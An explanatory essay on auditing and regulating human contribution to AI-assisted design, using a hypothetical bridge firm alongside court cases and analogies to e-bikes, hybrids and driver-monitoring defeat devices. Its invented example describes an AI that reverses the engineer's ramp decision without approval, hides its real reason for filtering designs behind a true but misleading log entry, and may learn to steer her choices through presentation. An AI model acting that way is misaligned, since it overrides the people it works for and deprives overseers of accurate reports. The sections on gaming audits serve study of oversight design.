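If the firm keeps a dated record of what Ruth and the AI each did, an examiner can estimate which of them better predicts the other's next move. *Transfer entropy* measures how much the AI's past reduces uncertainty about Ruth's next decision, beyond what her own past already reveals:

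*T*(AI → Ruth) = *H*(Ruth now | Ruth's past) − *H*(Ruth now | Ruth's past, AI's past)

Swapping the names gives the transfer entropy from Ruth to the AI. Suppose the AI sends a recommendation every evening, "yes" or "no" with equal probability and no pattern, and Ruth follows it 90% of the time the next morning. Her decision has an entropy of 1 bit if the recommendation is unknown and 0.47 bits if it is known, so the transfer entropy from the AI to Ruth is 0.53 bits. The transfer entropy from Ruth to the AI is 0, because her decisions do not help predict the AI's next recommendation.

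*Directed information* is closely related. It adds up the information over the whole record and also includes what the two share at the same moment. Amblard and Michel (2012), in *The relation between Granger causality and directed information theory*, show how the pieces fit together:

*total shared information* = *AI's past to Ruth* + *Ruth's past to AI* + *same-moment information*

The same-moment part doesn't show the direction of influence. If the AI recommends at nine and Ruth decides at ten, but the log records only the date, the examiner will find shared information but won't be able to tell who influenced whom. The firm would have to record times precisely enough to separate the two events.

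*Identifying Influential Actions in Human-Robot Interactions* (2026) uses transfer entropy to study how a robot's movements, especially how close it came, affected a person during a conversation. To compare influence in both directions, *Consensus between Epistemic Agents is Difficult* (2022) defines a score from −1 to 1 that reaches either extreme only when the transfer entropy in one direction is zero. Such a score can exaggerate a weak influence. If Ruth transfers nothing back, an AI that transfers 0.01 bits to her would get the same extreme score as one that transfers a whole bit.

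Transfer entropy and directed information measure prediction, so neither can establish cause. If a newspaper reports a flood, and the AI reads the story on Monday and Ruth reads it on Tuesday, the change in the AI's recommendations will predict her change of mind even if she never looks at them. Amblard and Michel stress that a result can change when the investigator includes a new measurement, which here could be the newspaper's coverage. They also distinguish these methods from interventions, which include ablation.

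The measures can also miss a real influence. *Information Flows?* (James, Barnett and Crutchfield, 2015) gives an example, adapted here to the lifting bridge. Suppose Ruth and the AI each send a signal at random half the time, and the deck moves if exactly one of them does. Ruth's signals alone do not help predict what the deck does, so the transfer entropy from her to the deck is zero, and so is the AI's. But changing either signal would change what the deck does every time. In the paper's second example, transfer entropy assigns one source a whole bit that comes from two sources together. *On Information Transfer in Control Dynamical Systems* (2017) gives three examples in which directed information fails to capture a system's true causal structure.

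Transfer entropy also doesn't detect the influence of a preference that never changes. If Ruth has asked for a ramp on every bridge for ten years and the AI always includes one, her requests never vary, so the transfer entropy from her to the AI is zero.

Ruth and the AI also change as they learn about each other, which makes the statistics harder. Analysts often check a result by shuffling one of the records and recalculating, to see how large a figure chance alone would produce. *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that this check fails when the behaviour of learning systems shifts over time. A firm could also train its AI to produce the desired figure. *Influence-Based Reward Modulation for Implicit Communication in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) uses transfer entropy in a robot's reward to raise or lower the influence between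 robot and human.

An examiner should therefore use these measures to decide where to look, and then run experiments in both directions. Changing what Ruth sends the AI tests her influence on it. Changing what Ruth sees, for example by showing one randomly chosen design in sunshine, tests the AI's influence on her. If she picks the sunny design in 80 trials out of 100, when chance would give about 12 or 13, the way the designs are drawn determines most of her choices.

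But influence from the AI is not always a bad sign. If the AI shows Ruth a flood map and she moves the bridge to higher ground, the transfer entropy could be as high as it was for the sunny drawings, but she is using evidence. The examiner can tell these cases apart by varying the weather in the drawings and the facts on the map separately. Ruth should respond to the facts and ignore the weather. If she has walked the site and knows the river, she should also reject a map that puts the flood on the wrong bank.

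## Auditing the path to a decision

To run these experiments, an examiner needs the *decision path*, the recorded sequence of inputs, proposals, choices and changes that led to an output. If the firm keeps only the final drawings and Ruth's signature, nobody can tell later whether she chose among eight designs or approved a single one, or which design the AI drew in sunshine.

### One footbridge, entry by entry

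Here is an invented log of one commission.

| Time | Who acted | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:05 | AI | Loads the town's brief and Ruth's standing note on ramps |
| Monday 09:40 | AI | Generates 256 designs and discards 248 |
| Monday 10:15 | AI | Shows Ruth the other eight, unranked |
| Monday 11:50 | Ruth | Rejects three designs, having opened six of the eight files |
| Monday 14:05 | Ruth | Moves the ramp on design 5 to the south bank, noting that wheelchair users come from there |
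| Monday 14:06 | AI | Warns that the new ramp would cost two trees |
| Monday 14:30 | Ruth | Picks design 5 |
| Tuesday 08:10 | AI | Moves the ramp back to the north bank to save money |
| Tuesday 09:00 | Ruth | Signs the drawings |

The log up to Monday evening is good evidence that Ruth contributed. She rejected designs, changed one for a reason the AI did not know, and kept to her choice after the warning about the trees. On Tuesday the AI undid her change, so the town will get the ramp on the wrong bank. If the log stopped at her choice, an auditor would credit her with a design that will not be built. The auditor therefore has to compare the design she chose with the one that left the office, and check whether she saw the difference. She signed fifty minutes after the AI moved the ramp, but no entry shows her opening the drawings.

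Small gaps in time can matter too, because if the AI had suggested the south bank at 14:04, the ramp would have been its idea and not hers. The log also needs screenshots, because a list of file names would not show which design had the sunshine.

The options Ruth never saw are the easiest for an audit to leave out. The AI cut 256 designs to 8, which takes 5 bits (log₂ 32), and Ruth cut 8 to 1, which takes 3. If the AI discarded every timber bridge, she had no say over timber, however carefully she compared the rest. To test whether the AI discards designs she would have chosen, the auditor could, on some new commissions, mix 20 discarded designs with the eight before Ruth sees any of them. If the AI's filter had nothing to do with her taste, she would pick a discarded design about 71% of the time (20/28). If she almost never does, the filter rarely removes a design she would have chosen.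 The firm does not need to store all the discarded designs if it keeps the AI's version, inputs and random settings, because the auditor can then generate them again.

### Who had the idea and who checked it

A log like this one could replace the patent office's presumption about who invented something with evidence, but the auditor would still have to summarise the log. For research papers, Tian and Narayanan object to percentage splits between human and machine. They propose instead that authors report where each substantial component, such as a lemma (a smaller result used to prove a larger one), came from and, separately, who checked it. If an AI supplies a lemma and the authors verify it, the proof can count as verified, but the lemma is still AI-assisted.

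Their scheme covers four stages of research: posing the problem, finding the solution, verifying it and writing it up. A problem can come from a human, from a human with an AI's refinements, or from an AI. The reasoning in a proof is rated at one of four levels: unchecked, checked by the authors or their collaborators, checked by an independent expert, or checked by software in a formal version. Calculations have a separate scale, because a correct calculation doesn't help if nobody has checked the argument that makes it relevant.

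The same kind of report on Ruth's bridge might look like this.

| Component | Where the idea came from | Who checked it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp on the south bank | Ruth | AI | Log |
| Beams | AI | Ruth | Inferred, because she opened the file |
| Handrail colour | AI | Nobody | Log |
| Ramp back on the north bank | AI | Nobody | Inferred, because she did not open the drawings |

The last column follows Tian and Narayanan's practice of marking a label with an asterisk when they had to infer it. They did this for a 2026 result on a communication channel that randomly deletes bits. The author described AI agents auditing one another and said he did not fully understand the proof, so Tian and Narayanan inferred that nobody had completely checked its reasoning. They labelled two parts of another paper differently because the AI produced the proof in one part under high-level direction,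 while the authors steered the investigation in the other much more closely.

In their survey, they also could not classify how the AI took part in 11 of the 24 results they compared, because the public accounts gave too little detail. No tax break depended on those accounts, and a firm that wanted to hide that its human contributor was only nominal would have a reason to be even vaguer.

Component reports work less well when two parties keep revising each other's work. If Ruth and the AI take turns revising a ramp forty times, its final shape may not come from either one alone. In such cases, Tian and Narayanan accept a general account of the collaboration, as long as it identifies any decisive contributions that can be separated.

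### Counting the steps the AI saved

An auditor with a detailed log can also ask how the person would have done the work alone. Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, estimate this from a recording of everything someone does on a computer. Software groups the clicks, keystrokes and screenshots into steps, such as writing code or reading the AI's reply. A language model then replaces each AI-assisted step with the steps an average person would have needed without the AI. If the real work took *n* steps and the imagined version takes *m*, then:

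*offloading score* = (*m* − *n*) / *m*

Suppose Ruth completes a commission in 12 steps, 10 of them by herself. In the other two, she asks the AI for designs and for drawings. Without the AI, the designs would have taken her 28 steps and the drawings 10, for a total of 10 + 28 + 10 = 48. The AI saved her 48 − 12 = 36 steps, so her score is 36/48 = 0.75. A high score means heavy reliance on the AI.

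Padmakumar and colleagues tested the score on 40 freelance programmers who built small web applications with any AI tools they liked. Half had one hour and half had four. Earlier research had found that people under time pressure rely more on tools, so a valid measure should be higher for the one-hour group. That group did score higher (0.451 against 0.308), a difference that chance would produce about 2% of the time. A larger share of its code also came from the AI (15.2% against 5.2%), but the evidence for that difference was weaker (*p* = 0.072). The programmers' own ratings of their mental effort hardly differed between the groups.

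The imagined steps are the weakest part of the method. Twenty of the programmers rated some of the replacements for their own steps and found more than 85% at least plausible. But a plausible step may not be the one that person would have taken, and the method assumes an average person anyway. Padmakumar and colleagues also checked the score against only one outside standard, time pressure.

The score would be easy to cheat if it were used as a legal test. Suppose Tom approves the finished bridge in one step, which replaces all 48. His score is 47/48, or 0.98. If he then spends the afternoon opening and scrolling through files, he might add 47 steps of his own. These count in both versions, so his score falls to 47/95, or 0.49, and he appears to rely on the AI much less than Ruth does. Ruth also gets no credit for walking the riverbank, because the software records only what happens on her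 screen. Padmakumar and colleagues designed the score to help people notice their own reliance on AI, a use that gives them no reason to cheat.

They also asked the programmers ten questions about how their own applications worked. People with higher scores tended to know less, but the correlation was weak (−0.145). It reached −0.440 only when the researchers excluded the 30% of programmers who relied on AI fairly heavily and still understood their code well. Since the researchers chose this group after seeing the results, the stronger figure is only suggestive. Several people in the group had used the AI to build features they did not know how to build themselves, and one described planning back and forth with it. An auditor should therefore not assume that someone who relies heavily on an AI has stopped thinking.

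### Making the log hard to forge

A firm that controls its own log could delete the entry for Tuesday at 08:10. To make this harder, engineers can use a *hash*, a short code that a formula computes from a file. Changing even one letter of the file gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same code. In a chained log, the hash for each entry also depends on the hash before it:

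*hₖ* = *H*(*hₖ₋₁*, *entryₖ*)

Here *H* is the formula, *entryₖ* is the *k*th entry and *hₖ* is its hash. If the firm alters one entry, that entry's hash and every later one will change. However, the firm could recalculate the whole chain in a moment. The chain protects the log only if someone outside the firm holds a copy of a recent hash.

Suppose the firm sends its latest hash to the regulator every evening. The hash is typically 32 bytes long and reveals nothing readable about the designs. Once the firm has sent Monday's hash, it can't change Monday's entries without the regulator noticing. It can still delete Tuesday's 08:10 entry before it sends that evening's hash, so sending a hash after every entry would be safer.

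A *digital signature* links an entry to whoever made it. The signer uses a secret key to produce a code for the entry, and anyone can check that code with the matching public key. If Ruth keeps her key on a card and the AI has a different key, her colleagues cannot write entries in her name without her card. Secure hardware can strengthen this with a chip built to keep the key inside and sign only what an approved program produces, so the firm cannot quietly replace that program with one that invents entries.

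All of this can work perfectly without showing anything about Tom's thinking. His signature proves only that somebody used his card to approve a particular file at a particular time, not that he read the file or even that he was holding the card. The log also misses whatever happens outside it. A colleague could phone Ruth and tell her which bridge to pick, or the firm could stage the whole record by giving her a script.

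Keystroke histories are slightly more direct evidence of the work, because people who compose a text usually pause, delete and go back. When Padmakumar and colleagues estimated how much code came from AI, they treated typed fragments that matched the final code as evidence of human work, and heavy pasting as evidence of AI. This is reasonable for freelancers who have no reason to hide their AI use. But Tom could defeat it by retyping the AI's report from his phone, or by running a program that types it for him with convincing mistakes.

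### Creation records in court

Chinese courts have already dealt with good, poor and missing records in copyright cases over AI-generated images, where the claimant must show enough human creative input.

In February 2023, a man named Li used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make a portrait of a girl at dusk. Another man published it without permission and cut off Li's watermark. Li had chosen more than 150 prompts, set the technical parameters and adjusted both until the picture matched his idea, according to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Beijing Internet Court Grants Copyright to AI-Generated Image for the First Time* (2024). The court, which ruled in Li's favor, ran a small ablation test. It found that changing individual prompts or parameters produced different images, according to the translated summary in China IP Law Update's *Early Jurisprudence from Beijing on the Intersection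 of Artificial Intelligence*.

A designer of children's chairs lost a copyright case in 2025. She had used the image generator Midjourney to make three pictures of butterfly-shaped chairs, and a manufacturer produced similar chairs after licensing talks failed. During the case, she entered almost the same prompts again but could not reproduce the pictures. The court in Zhangjiagang wanted clear documentation of her choices and changes, which she could not supply, and her appeal failed, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *A Chinese court finds that AI-generated images are not protected by copyright* (2025).

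Her second attempt, like the repeat run in an ablation test, showed that the prompts did not determine the result. She could still have contributed by choosing among many pictures and revising the best, but only a record made at the time could have shown this.

A record made after the work is finished may be worthless as evidence. In a case that the Beijing Internet Court announced in September 2025, a creator named Zhou claimed copyright in a picture of a cat pendant but had no original generation records. National Law Review reports that the court rejected Zhou's offer to show how the software could make such a picture, calling it an "after-the-fact simulation". The re-creations were not consistent or comparable with the original process, according to Linklaters' *Documentation of creative processes is crucial to claim copyright in AI-generated works*. Zhou also lost on appeal. Judge Wang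 Yanjie advised creators to keep their prompts, sketches, successive versions, and notes of what they selected and modified.

Lawyers disagree about whether the courts have become stricter. Chambers' *Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) describes a shift from accepting basic human selection to demanding rigorous records. Technology's Legal Edge argues that the courts applied the same principle to different facts, since the successful claimants had refined their pictures over many rounds while the chair designer claimed the first output. On either view, people who refine their work over many rounds have more to record.

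Demanding records can also be unfair. An online platform hid a 200-word post by a user named Tang because its software had classified it as unlabelled AI writing. The Beijing Internet Court said that a user should normally offer some evidence of human authorship, such as a manuscript. But Tang had written the post on the spot, so the court thought it unreasonable to ask for one. It ruled against the platform, which had not adequately explained how its software reached the result. A human-contribution rule could similarly require full logs for a bridge design but not for a two-line email.

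These rulings guide other Chinese courts but do not bind them. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued its first general guidance on AI disputes, which left open whether AI-generated works can have copyright (National Law Review, *China's Supreme People's Court Issues First National Judicial Rules on AI Disputes*). But the guidance recognises a person as the inventor of an AI-assisted invention if that person made a creative contribution to its substantive features. To prove such a contribution, Legal 500's guide for companies, *最高法《AI纠纷意见》出炉，企业该注意哪些知识产权问题？* (2026), suggests keeping records of prompts and parameter changes, along with experiment designs and minutes of research meetings.

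The guidance also contains an adverse-inference rule, which Chang Tsi & Partners' *China's First Judicial Rules On AI Disputes* (2026) places in Article 17. If a party controls a record and refuses without good reason to produce it, the court may decide the disputed fact against that party. This would suit a human-contribution rule, because the firm holds nearly all the evidence. Without the exception for good reasons, a firm where Ruth works hard could lose its status because a server-room fire destroyed its records.

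### Recordings from an implant

Ruth's implant could sign its recordings much as her card signs her approvals. To stop the firm from replaying last year's signals, an inspector could send the implant a random number that it must include in the signed recording. If a scan also shows that the chip is in Ruth's head, the inspector has good evidence that the signal came from her brain in the last few seconds. This does not show that she meant anything by the signal, because the implant that read her reactions to bridges while she watched television would produce equally genuine signatures.

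The recording might also reveal much more than her choice of bridge. Brain data can contain signs of depression or post-traumatic stress disorder, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?* (2026). Nita Farahany, a Duke University professor who advises lawmakers on mental privacy, fears that workers will avoid even thinking about things that could upset an employer, such as organising a union. Alexander Kies of RWTH Aachen University expects employers to start by monitoring fatigue and then use the data for management decisions. Recordings made for an audit could also be reused for other purposes.

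Several US states now regulate such data. Mondaq's *You Read My Mind* compares four of their laws.

| State | What the law covers | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Neural data used, or intended for use, in identification | Consent before collection or disclosure |
| California | Data from the brain, spinal cord or other nerves, including employees' data | Notice, and a limited right to opt out |
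| Connecticut | Data from the brain and spinal cord only | Consent before use or disclosure |
| Montana | Neural data held by organisations that handle genetic data or sell genetic tests | Consent, and separate consent for disclosure to third parties |

Colorado's law covers only data used to identify someone, which arguably includes Ruth's recordings if an inspector uses them to prove that the signals are hers. The law also requires that people consent freely, and it is doubtful that Ruth does if she will lose her job by refusing. Montana's law would probably not apply to a firm of bridge designers.

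A new California law could prevent the recording. Assembly Bill 1883, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, bars employers from using AI-powered surveillance tools to collect employees' neural data. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $500 per violation, according to Hunton's *California Enacts New Restrictions on AI-Based Employee Monitoring* (2026). The law defines a surveillance tool as almost any device that collects data on employees by means other than a person watching them, which, read literally, could include an implant that sends an employee's signals to the firm's AI. The law may not cover Ruth, because she is a partner, but it would cover a colleague she employs.

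The law's exception for tools that ensure safety might cover the person who supervises the lifting bridge, but it is hard to see how it would cover somebody choosing between footbridge designs. The law restricts employers, not government inspectors, but an inspector cannot examine a recording that the firm was never allowed to make. California could therefore require proof of human contribution under one law and forbid the most direct proof under another, unless legislators added an exception for it.

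An inspector could instead rely on the drawings, the screens Ruth saw, and her clicks and keystrokes, none of which are neural data. Inferences from keystroke pace or heart rate also fall outside the definition, as the Los Angeles Times' *California Bill Would Bar AI Tools From Reading Workers' Brain Data* (2026) noted while the bill was before the state senate. But the definition covers any information from measuring the nervous system, so a rejection that Ruth sends through her implant may count as neural data, even though the same rejection typed on a keyboard does not.

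One compromise would be to keep the raw signals inside the implant. Its secure chip could run an ablation test, feeding a copy of the decoder noise instead of the user's signals, and release only a signed total, such as "58 of 60 outputs changed". The inspector would learn that the signals affected the outputs without seeing the signals themselves. Lawmakers would still have to decide whether producing that total counts as collecting neural data.

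### What the AI leaves out

The entry for Monday at 09:40 records that the AI discarded 248 designs, but not why. The firm could have the AI write down its reasons, but those reasons would also be AI output and may not describe what produced the choice.

Suppose the AI has learned that Ruth takes longer to approve timber bridges, so it stops showing them to her. It writes in the log that timber needs more maintenance. This is true, and every entry carries a valid signature, but the auditor will reach the wrong conclusion about why the AI left timber out. Ruth will too, since she can't know that the AI did it because she was slower to approve timber.

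The auditor can test the stated reason by running the AI again on the same commission with the maintenance cost of timber set to zero. If every timber design still disappears, maintenance was not the main reason. Finding the real reason is harder, because the auditor would have to think of testing Ruth's approval speed. The AI's supplier may also have withdrawn the version the firm used by the time anyone investigates.

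Courts can put some of this burden on whoever controls the system. Tang's platform lost because it could not explain its software's verdict. Under the Supreme People's Court's guidance, an AI developer who denies infringing copyright must produce the sources of its training data, records of the training process and an account of how the model operates. A regulator could tell Ruth's firm that any filtering it cannot explain will count as the AI's decision rather than hers. The firm might respond by showing her all 256 designs, but if each came with a 300-word summary, she would need about five hours just to read the summaries.

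## Designs that meet the rule with the least human input

A firm that has to pay for five hours of reading per commission will look for a cheaper way to satisfy the auditor. Minimal-compliance design means building a system to pass a rule's test with the least human contribution the test allows. The firm can do this without lying, because it can tell the regulator exactly how its system works and still keep Ruth's part as small as the rule's wording permits.

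### How much of Ruth's time a firm will buy

Let *h* be the hours Ruth really works on each bridge. *L*(*h*) is the performance the firm loses by involving her, including her pay and the delay, minus the value of any improvement she makes. *p*(*h*) is the chance that the firm fails an audit, and *F* is the fine. The firm wants to minimise:

*total cost* = *L*(*h*) + *p*(*h*) × *F*

It adds hours until the next one would cost more than it saves in expected fines. In an invented example, each hour costs 4 and the fine is 100.

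| Ruth's hours per bridge | Performance lost | Chance of failing the audit | Expected fine | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 4 | 30% | 30 | 34 |
| 2 | 8 | 18% | 18 | 26 |
| 3 | 12 | 12% | 12 | 24 |
| 4 | 16 | 9% | 9 | 25 |

The firm stops at three hours, because the fourth would cost 4 and save only 3. The number of hours a good bridge needs affects this choice only through the firm's own costs. If rivals get faster and each hour of waiting for Ruth costs 13, the firm stops after one hour. If the fine doubles while an hour still costs 4, the fourth hour becomes worthwhile.

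The firm may also be able to buy the appearance of Ruth's work without the work. Faking is cheaper than complying if:

*C*(real) − *C*(fake) > *F* × [*p*(fake) − *p*(real)]

Here *C* is the cost of each option before fines. Suppose three real hours cost 12 and a convincing imitation costs 2. With a fine of 100, the imitation is cheaper unless it fails the audit at least 10 percentage points more often than real work does. Likewise, the fine in the earlier footbridge example had to exceed 280 because Ruth's firm cost 28 more than the nominal firm, which was only 10 percentage points more likely to fail the audit.

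If the audit cannot distinguish real work from imitation, the right-hand side is zero and no fine is large enough. Lawmakers then have to improve the test, make real work cheaper or make imitation more expensive.

The model leaves out conscience. Many engineers would refuse to sign off on bridges they had not looked at, whatever the fine. But a firm without such scruples can charge less, so honest engineers may lose clients to it over time.

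### Five designs and the tests they exploit

| Design | Test it exploits | What it costs the firm | What the examiner should ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added delay | Minimum time per decision | Speed | Did anybody work during the wait? |
| Trivial choices | Number of choices, or bits supplied | Almost nothing | Would anyone affected by the bridge care? |
| Unpredictable but meaningless input | Information share | Quality, unless the input affects only trivia | Would the human decide the same way again, for a reason? |
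| Needless dependency | Removing the human | Reliability | Could someone who knows nothing about bridges supply the signal? |
| Arranged options | Records of free choice, and most removal tests | Almost nothing | Does the human's choice change with the presentation? |

A needless dependency makes a person indispensable without giving her anything to decide. Suppose the AI cannot release any drawings until Ruth enters a code that only she knows. If the examiner removes her, the firm stops, so she seems to determine every bridge. The examiner can test this by giving the code to a stranger and seeing whether the bridges change. The design is also bad for the firm, because nobody gets any drawings while Ruth is on holiday.

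The model implies that firms should prefer the designs that cost least. Delay is unattractive to a firm that competes on speed. Coin-flipping gets the maximum score for information but ruins the inspections, so a firm would limit the randomness to details such as the lettering, which makes it a trivial choice. The remaining designs are trivial choices and arranged options. A published list of material features deals with many trivial choices, at least for familiar products.

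Arranged options are harder to detect, because a person can choose carefully between very different designs and still be swayed by which one the AI drew in sunshine. An AI trained to win approval quickly may learn this tactic even if nobody at the firm planned it. A rule that punished only deliberate evasion would therefore miss some of the most effective ways to minimize human input.

Combining tests makes imitation harder, because a waiting period doesn't increase the information share and a secret code doesn't improve the quality of the bridges. But every extra test burdens the firms that were already complying. Legislators and manufacturers have faced this trade-off with other machines that depend on people.

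### Pedals that turn without effort

EU law treats an electric bicycle as a bicycle only if the motor helps solely while the rider pedals, has a continuous rated power of at most 250 watts and cuts out at 25 km/h, according to *Questions about e-bikes/EPACS* by ZIV, the German bicycle industry's association. Meeting these conditions is valuable because the owner needs no insurance, can ride without a helmet and may use cycle paths.

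Manufacturers can detect pedalling with a cadence sensor, which registers whether the rider is pedalling, or a torque sensor, which registers how hard, as Where The Road Forks' *Torque Sensor Vs Cadence Sensor E-Bikes* explains. Cadence sensors are cheaper. The EU requires only that the crank, the arm that holds the pedal, be turning, and manufacturers typically add a cadence sensor to satisfy this, according to the sensor maker Sensitivus. The bicycle maker Gazelle tells buyers in *All About eBikes* that cadence sensors give steady assistance "at any pedal pressure". A rider can therefore legally, and without tampering with the bike, turn the pedals with hardly any effort and let the motor do nearly all the work.

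ZIV thinks the existing conditions no longer separate bicycles from motor vehicles clearly enough. BikeRadar's *Is the definition of an ebike about to change?* reports that ZIV proposes limiting the motor to four times the rider's power, or six times at up to 15 km/h, with a maximum of 750 watts at the wheel. The rider would then provide at least a fifth of the total power at the four-to-one limit and at least a seventh at the six-to-one limit. This would set a legal minimum for human contribution, though it would apply to physical effort rather than judgement.

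A similar limit already applies to speed pedelecs, a faster class of electric bicycle that can assist riders up to 45 km/h. The motor's continuous rated power may be no more than four times human power. Sensitivus puts human power at 200 to 300 watts for most people, which allows a motor of around 1,000 watts. This ratio works because the output of legs and motors can both be measured in watts. Ruth's judgement and her AI's can't be measured in a common unit, so a regulator could not simply copy the formula.

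Measuring effort also puts people who can exert less of it at a disadvantage. If the motor can supply up to four times the rider's power, a rider who produces 150 watts gets up to 600 from the motor, while a weaker rider who produces only 50 gets up to 200 despite needing more help. BikeRadar's *Open letter opposing ‘restrictive’ ebike regulations gains 200 signatories from cycling industry* reports the signatories' objection that the proposal could punish elderly and disabled people. ZIV replies that people with special requirements should have a separate vehicle category. A human-contribution rule based on effort would meet the same objection from people who think slowly or tire easily.

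An article in the trade magazine BikeBiz proposes a minimum pedalling speed instead. Its writer noticed that many electric bicycles wear out only three or four of their sprockets, which suggests that riders change the motor setting instead of the gear. This wear shows which gears people use but not how hard they push. A minimum pedalling speed would have the same weakness as the cadence sensor, since people can spin the pedals quickly in a low gear.

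### Cars that could have run on electricity

A plug-in hybrid car has a rechargeable battery and electric motor as well as a petrol or diesel engine. Its emissions depend on how often the driver uses each, so the EU's official test includes an assumption called the utility factor, *U*, the expected share of distance driven in electric mode:

*official emissions* = *U* × *emissions in electric mode* + (1 − *U*) × *emissions in engine mode*

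A hypothetical car emits nothing in electric mode and 200 grams of CO₂ per kilometre otherwise. Its official figure is 32 grams per kilometre if *U* is 84% and 146 grams if *U* is 27%.

Those two percentages come from plug-in hybrids in the EU. According to Transport & Environment's *Smoke screen*, the EU's factor assumed an average of 84% electric driving for cars registered from 2021 to 2023, but data from their fuel meters showed 27%. Transport & Environment campaigns against plug-in hybrids, but official figures also show a large gap between test and road emissions. In the European Commission's *Commission report under Article 12(3) of Regulation (EU) 2019/631* (2024), plug-in hybrids registered in 2021 emitted 139.4 grams per kilometre on the road, against 39.6 in the test. Ordinary petrol and diesel cars exceeded their test figures by only about 21%, so the main error was the assumption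 about how people would use plug-in hybrids.

Carmakers gained from the error because the EU fines those whose new cars emit too much on average. Transport & Environment estimates that four groups avoided more than €5 billion in fines between 2021 and 2023. In the model above, this is the expected penalty saved. The estimate assumes the companies would have sold the same mix of cars under a more accurate test, but they would probably have sold more fully electric cars to avoid the fines.

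The formula also rewarded a longer electric range, which raises the utility factor and lowers official emissions whether or not anyone plugs the car in. Between 2021 and 2023, the average electric range of Mercedes-Benz's GLC plug-in hybrids rose from 44 to 112 km. Over the same period, the official emissions of the group's plug-in hybrids fell by about 55%, but their emissions on the road fell by only 6%. Buyers may want a longer range for its own sake, so this does not prove that Mercedes-Benz designed the cars around the formula.

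The carmaker gets the credit for a plug-in hybrid, but the driver decides whether to charge it. Transport & Environment suspects that people with company fuel cards often don't. A human-contribution rule could have the same weakness. A regulator might approve a supplier's AI product because it lets an engineer reject designs, but the engineer's employer decides whether she has time to reject any.

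The EU planned to lower the utility factor in two steps. Öko-Institut, a German research institute, estimates that real fuel consumption exceeded the official figure by over 300% under the original factor. The first step, in force since 2025, cuts the gap to about 100%, and the second would cut it to about 40%. Transport & Environment calculates that the gap after the second step would be 18%, using emissions data for cars registered from 2021 to 2023.

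Meanwhile, the gap between plug-in hybrids' emissions on the road and in the test widened. Those registered in 2024 emitted 145 grams per kilometre on the road and 24 in the test, according to Transport & Environment's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*.

The second step was due on 29 November 2026. Fakti.bg's *EU postpones stricter CO2 rules for plug-in hybrids* reports that the European Commission has proposed postponing it until 2030 for cars with an electric range of at least 80 km. The European Parliament and member states can still object. The Commission wants to give manufacturers time to invest and to encourage longer ranges. But Transport & Environment had found the widest gap between road and test results in cars with a range above 75 km, so the exemption would apply to the cars for which the formula has been least accurate.

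The proposal would also update the factors regularly from road data after 2030. A human-contribution rule should include a similar provision from the start, because once firms have built products around a generous test, they have money at stake in keeping it.

### Firemen on locomotives without a fire

On a steam locomotive, the fireman kept the fire burning. A diesel has no fire to tend, but the National Diesel Agreement of 1950 between the US railroads and the firemen's union required a fireman on each engine crew. *The Diesel Firemen Issue on the Railroads*, on okthepk.ca, reports that in 1959 the railroads set out to change this and other working rules, which they said wasted more than $500 million a year. That figure covered far more than firemen. In Canada, the same union had already accepted, after two strikes and a Royal Commission, that diesels in freight and yard service did not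 need firemen.

A US presidential commission reported in 1962 that freight and yard locomotives needed a fireman for safety only in rare situations. Congress ordered compulsory arbitration in August 1963, and the arbitrators ruled that November, according to a court opinion published by vLex. Time reported that the arbitrators found almost all of the 33,000 firemen on diesel freight and yard trains "not necessary" and said the railroads should phase them out gradually.

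The arbitrators still required a safeguard for rare situations. They allowed a railroad to drop the fireman from yard locomotives only after it installed a dead-man control, which stops the locomotive if the driver becomes incapacitated. The D.C. Circuit's *Bhd. of Locomotive Firemen & Enginemen v. Bangor & Aroostook R.R.* (1969) quotes this condition. A regulator could likewise require a firm, before it lets Ruth go, to show what would catch the one dangerous bridge in a thousand that she refuses.

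However, Judge Leventhal noted in the same case that, under a 1967 ruling, runs created after the award again fell under the 1950 agreement, which required a fireman on each crew.

The fireman's job was real work when steam locomotives needed it, and the agreement preserved the title after the work had gone. A rule that defined contribution as the presence of a named kind of worker could do the same for bridge engineers. It would also create a group with a strong interest in keeping the rule. The firemen's union represented about 27,800 employees of the large railroads, only 4.1% of their workforce but more than 99% of the firemen, according to the National Mediation Board's *PEB 164 Report*.

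People who want to protect incomes may see little wrong with this, since firemen kept their wages for years. Employers objected that they were paying for work nobody needed.

### Weights on a steering wheel

Tesla's Autopilot steers the car but still needs an attentive driver. The car checks for hands on the steering wheel and warns the driver if it detects none. In 2018 a company sold a $199 device called Autopilot Buddy that imitated the input from a driver's hands, according to Digital Trends' *NHTSA nixes Autopilot Buddy, a Tesla attention-detection cheating device*. The company marketed it as a "nag reduction device". The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, ordered the company to stop selling it, according to the agency's *CONSUMER ADVISORY* (2018).

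Hands on a wheel are only a sign that the driver is paying attention. A driver can daydream while holding the wheel, and the device can produce the same sign without a hand. An approval button has the same two weaknesses, because Tom can press it without thinking and a machine could press it for him.

Banning one product did not end the practice. A Chinese driver named Wang got drunk, switched on his car's assisted driving and fell asleep in the passenger seat. He had installed a device that mimicked a grip on the steering wheel, and police found him after the car stopped in the middle of a road, according to The Straits Times' *China top court says drivers responsible despite autonomous technology*. The trial court sentenced him to a month and fifteen days of detention and fined him 4,000 yuan, about $560 (Evelyn, 2026, *China's top court rules drivers liable even with assisted driving activated*).

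In February 2026 China's Supreme People's Court made the case a guide for lower courts. The court held that people who activate assisted driving and deliberately evade its monitoring bear full criminal liability wherever they sit. Wang was therefore legally the driver, although he contributed nothing to the driving. A law could likewise make Tom liable for every bridge his firm sends out without making him a contributor. Liability would still help, because Tom would want more money to accept the risk, which would make a nominal human more expensive.

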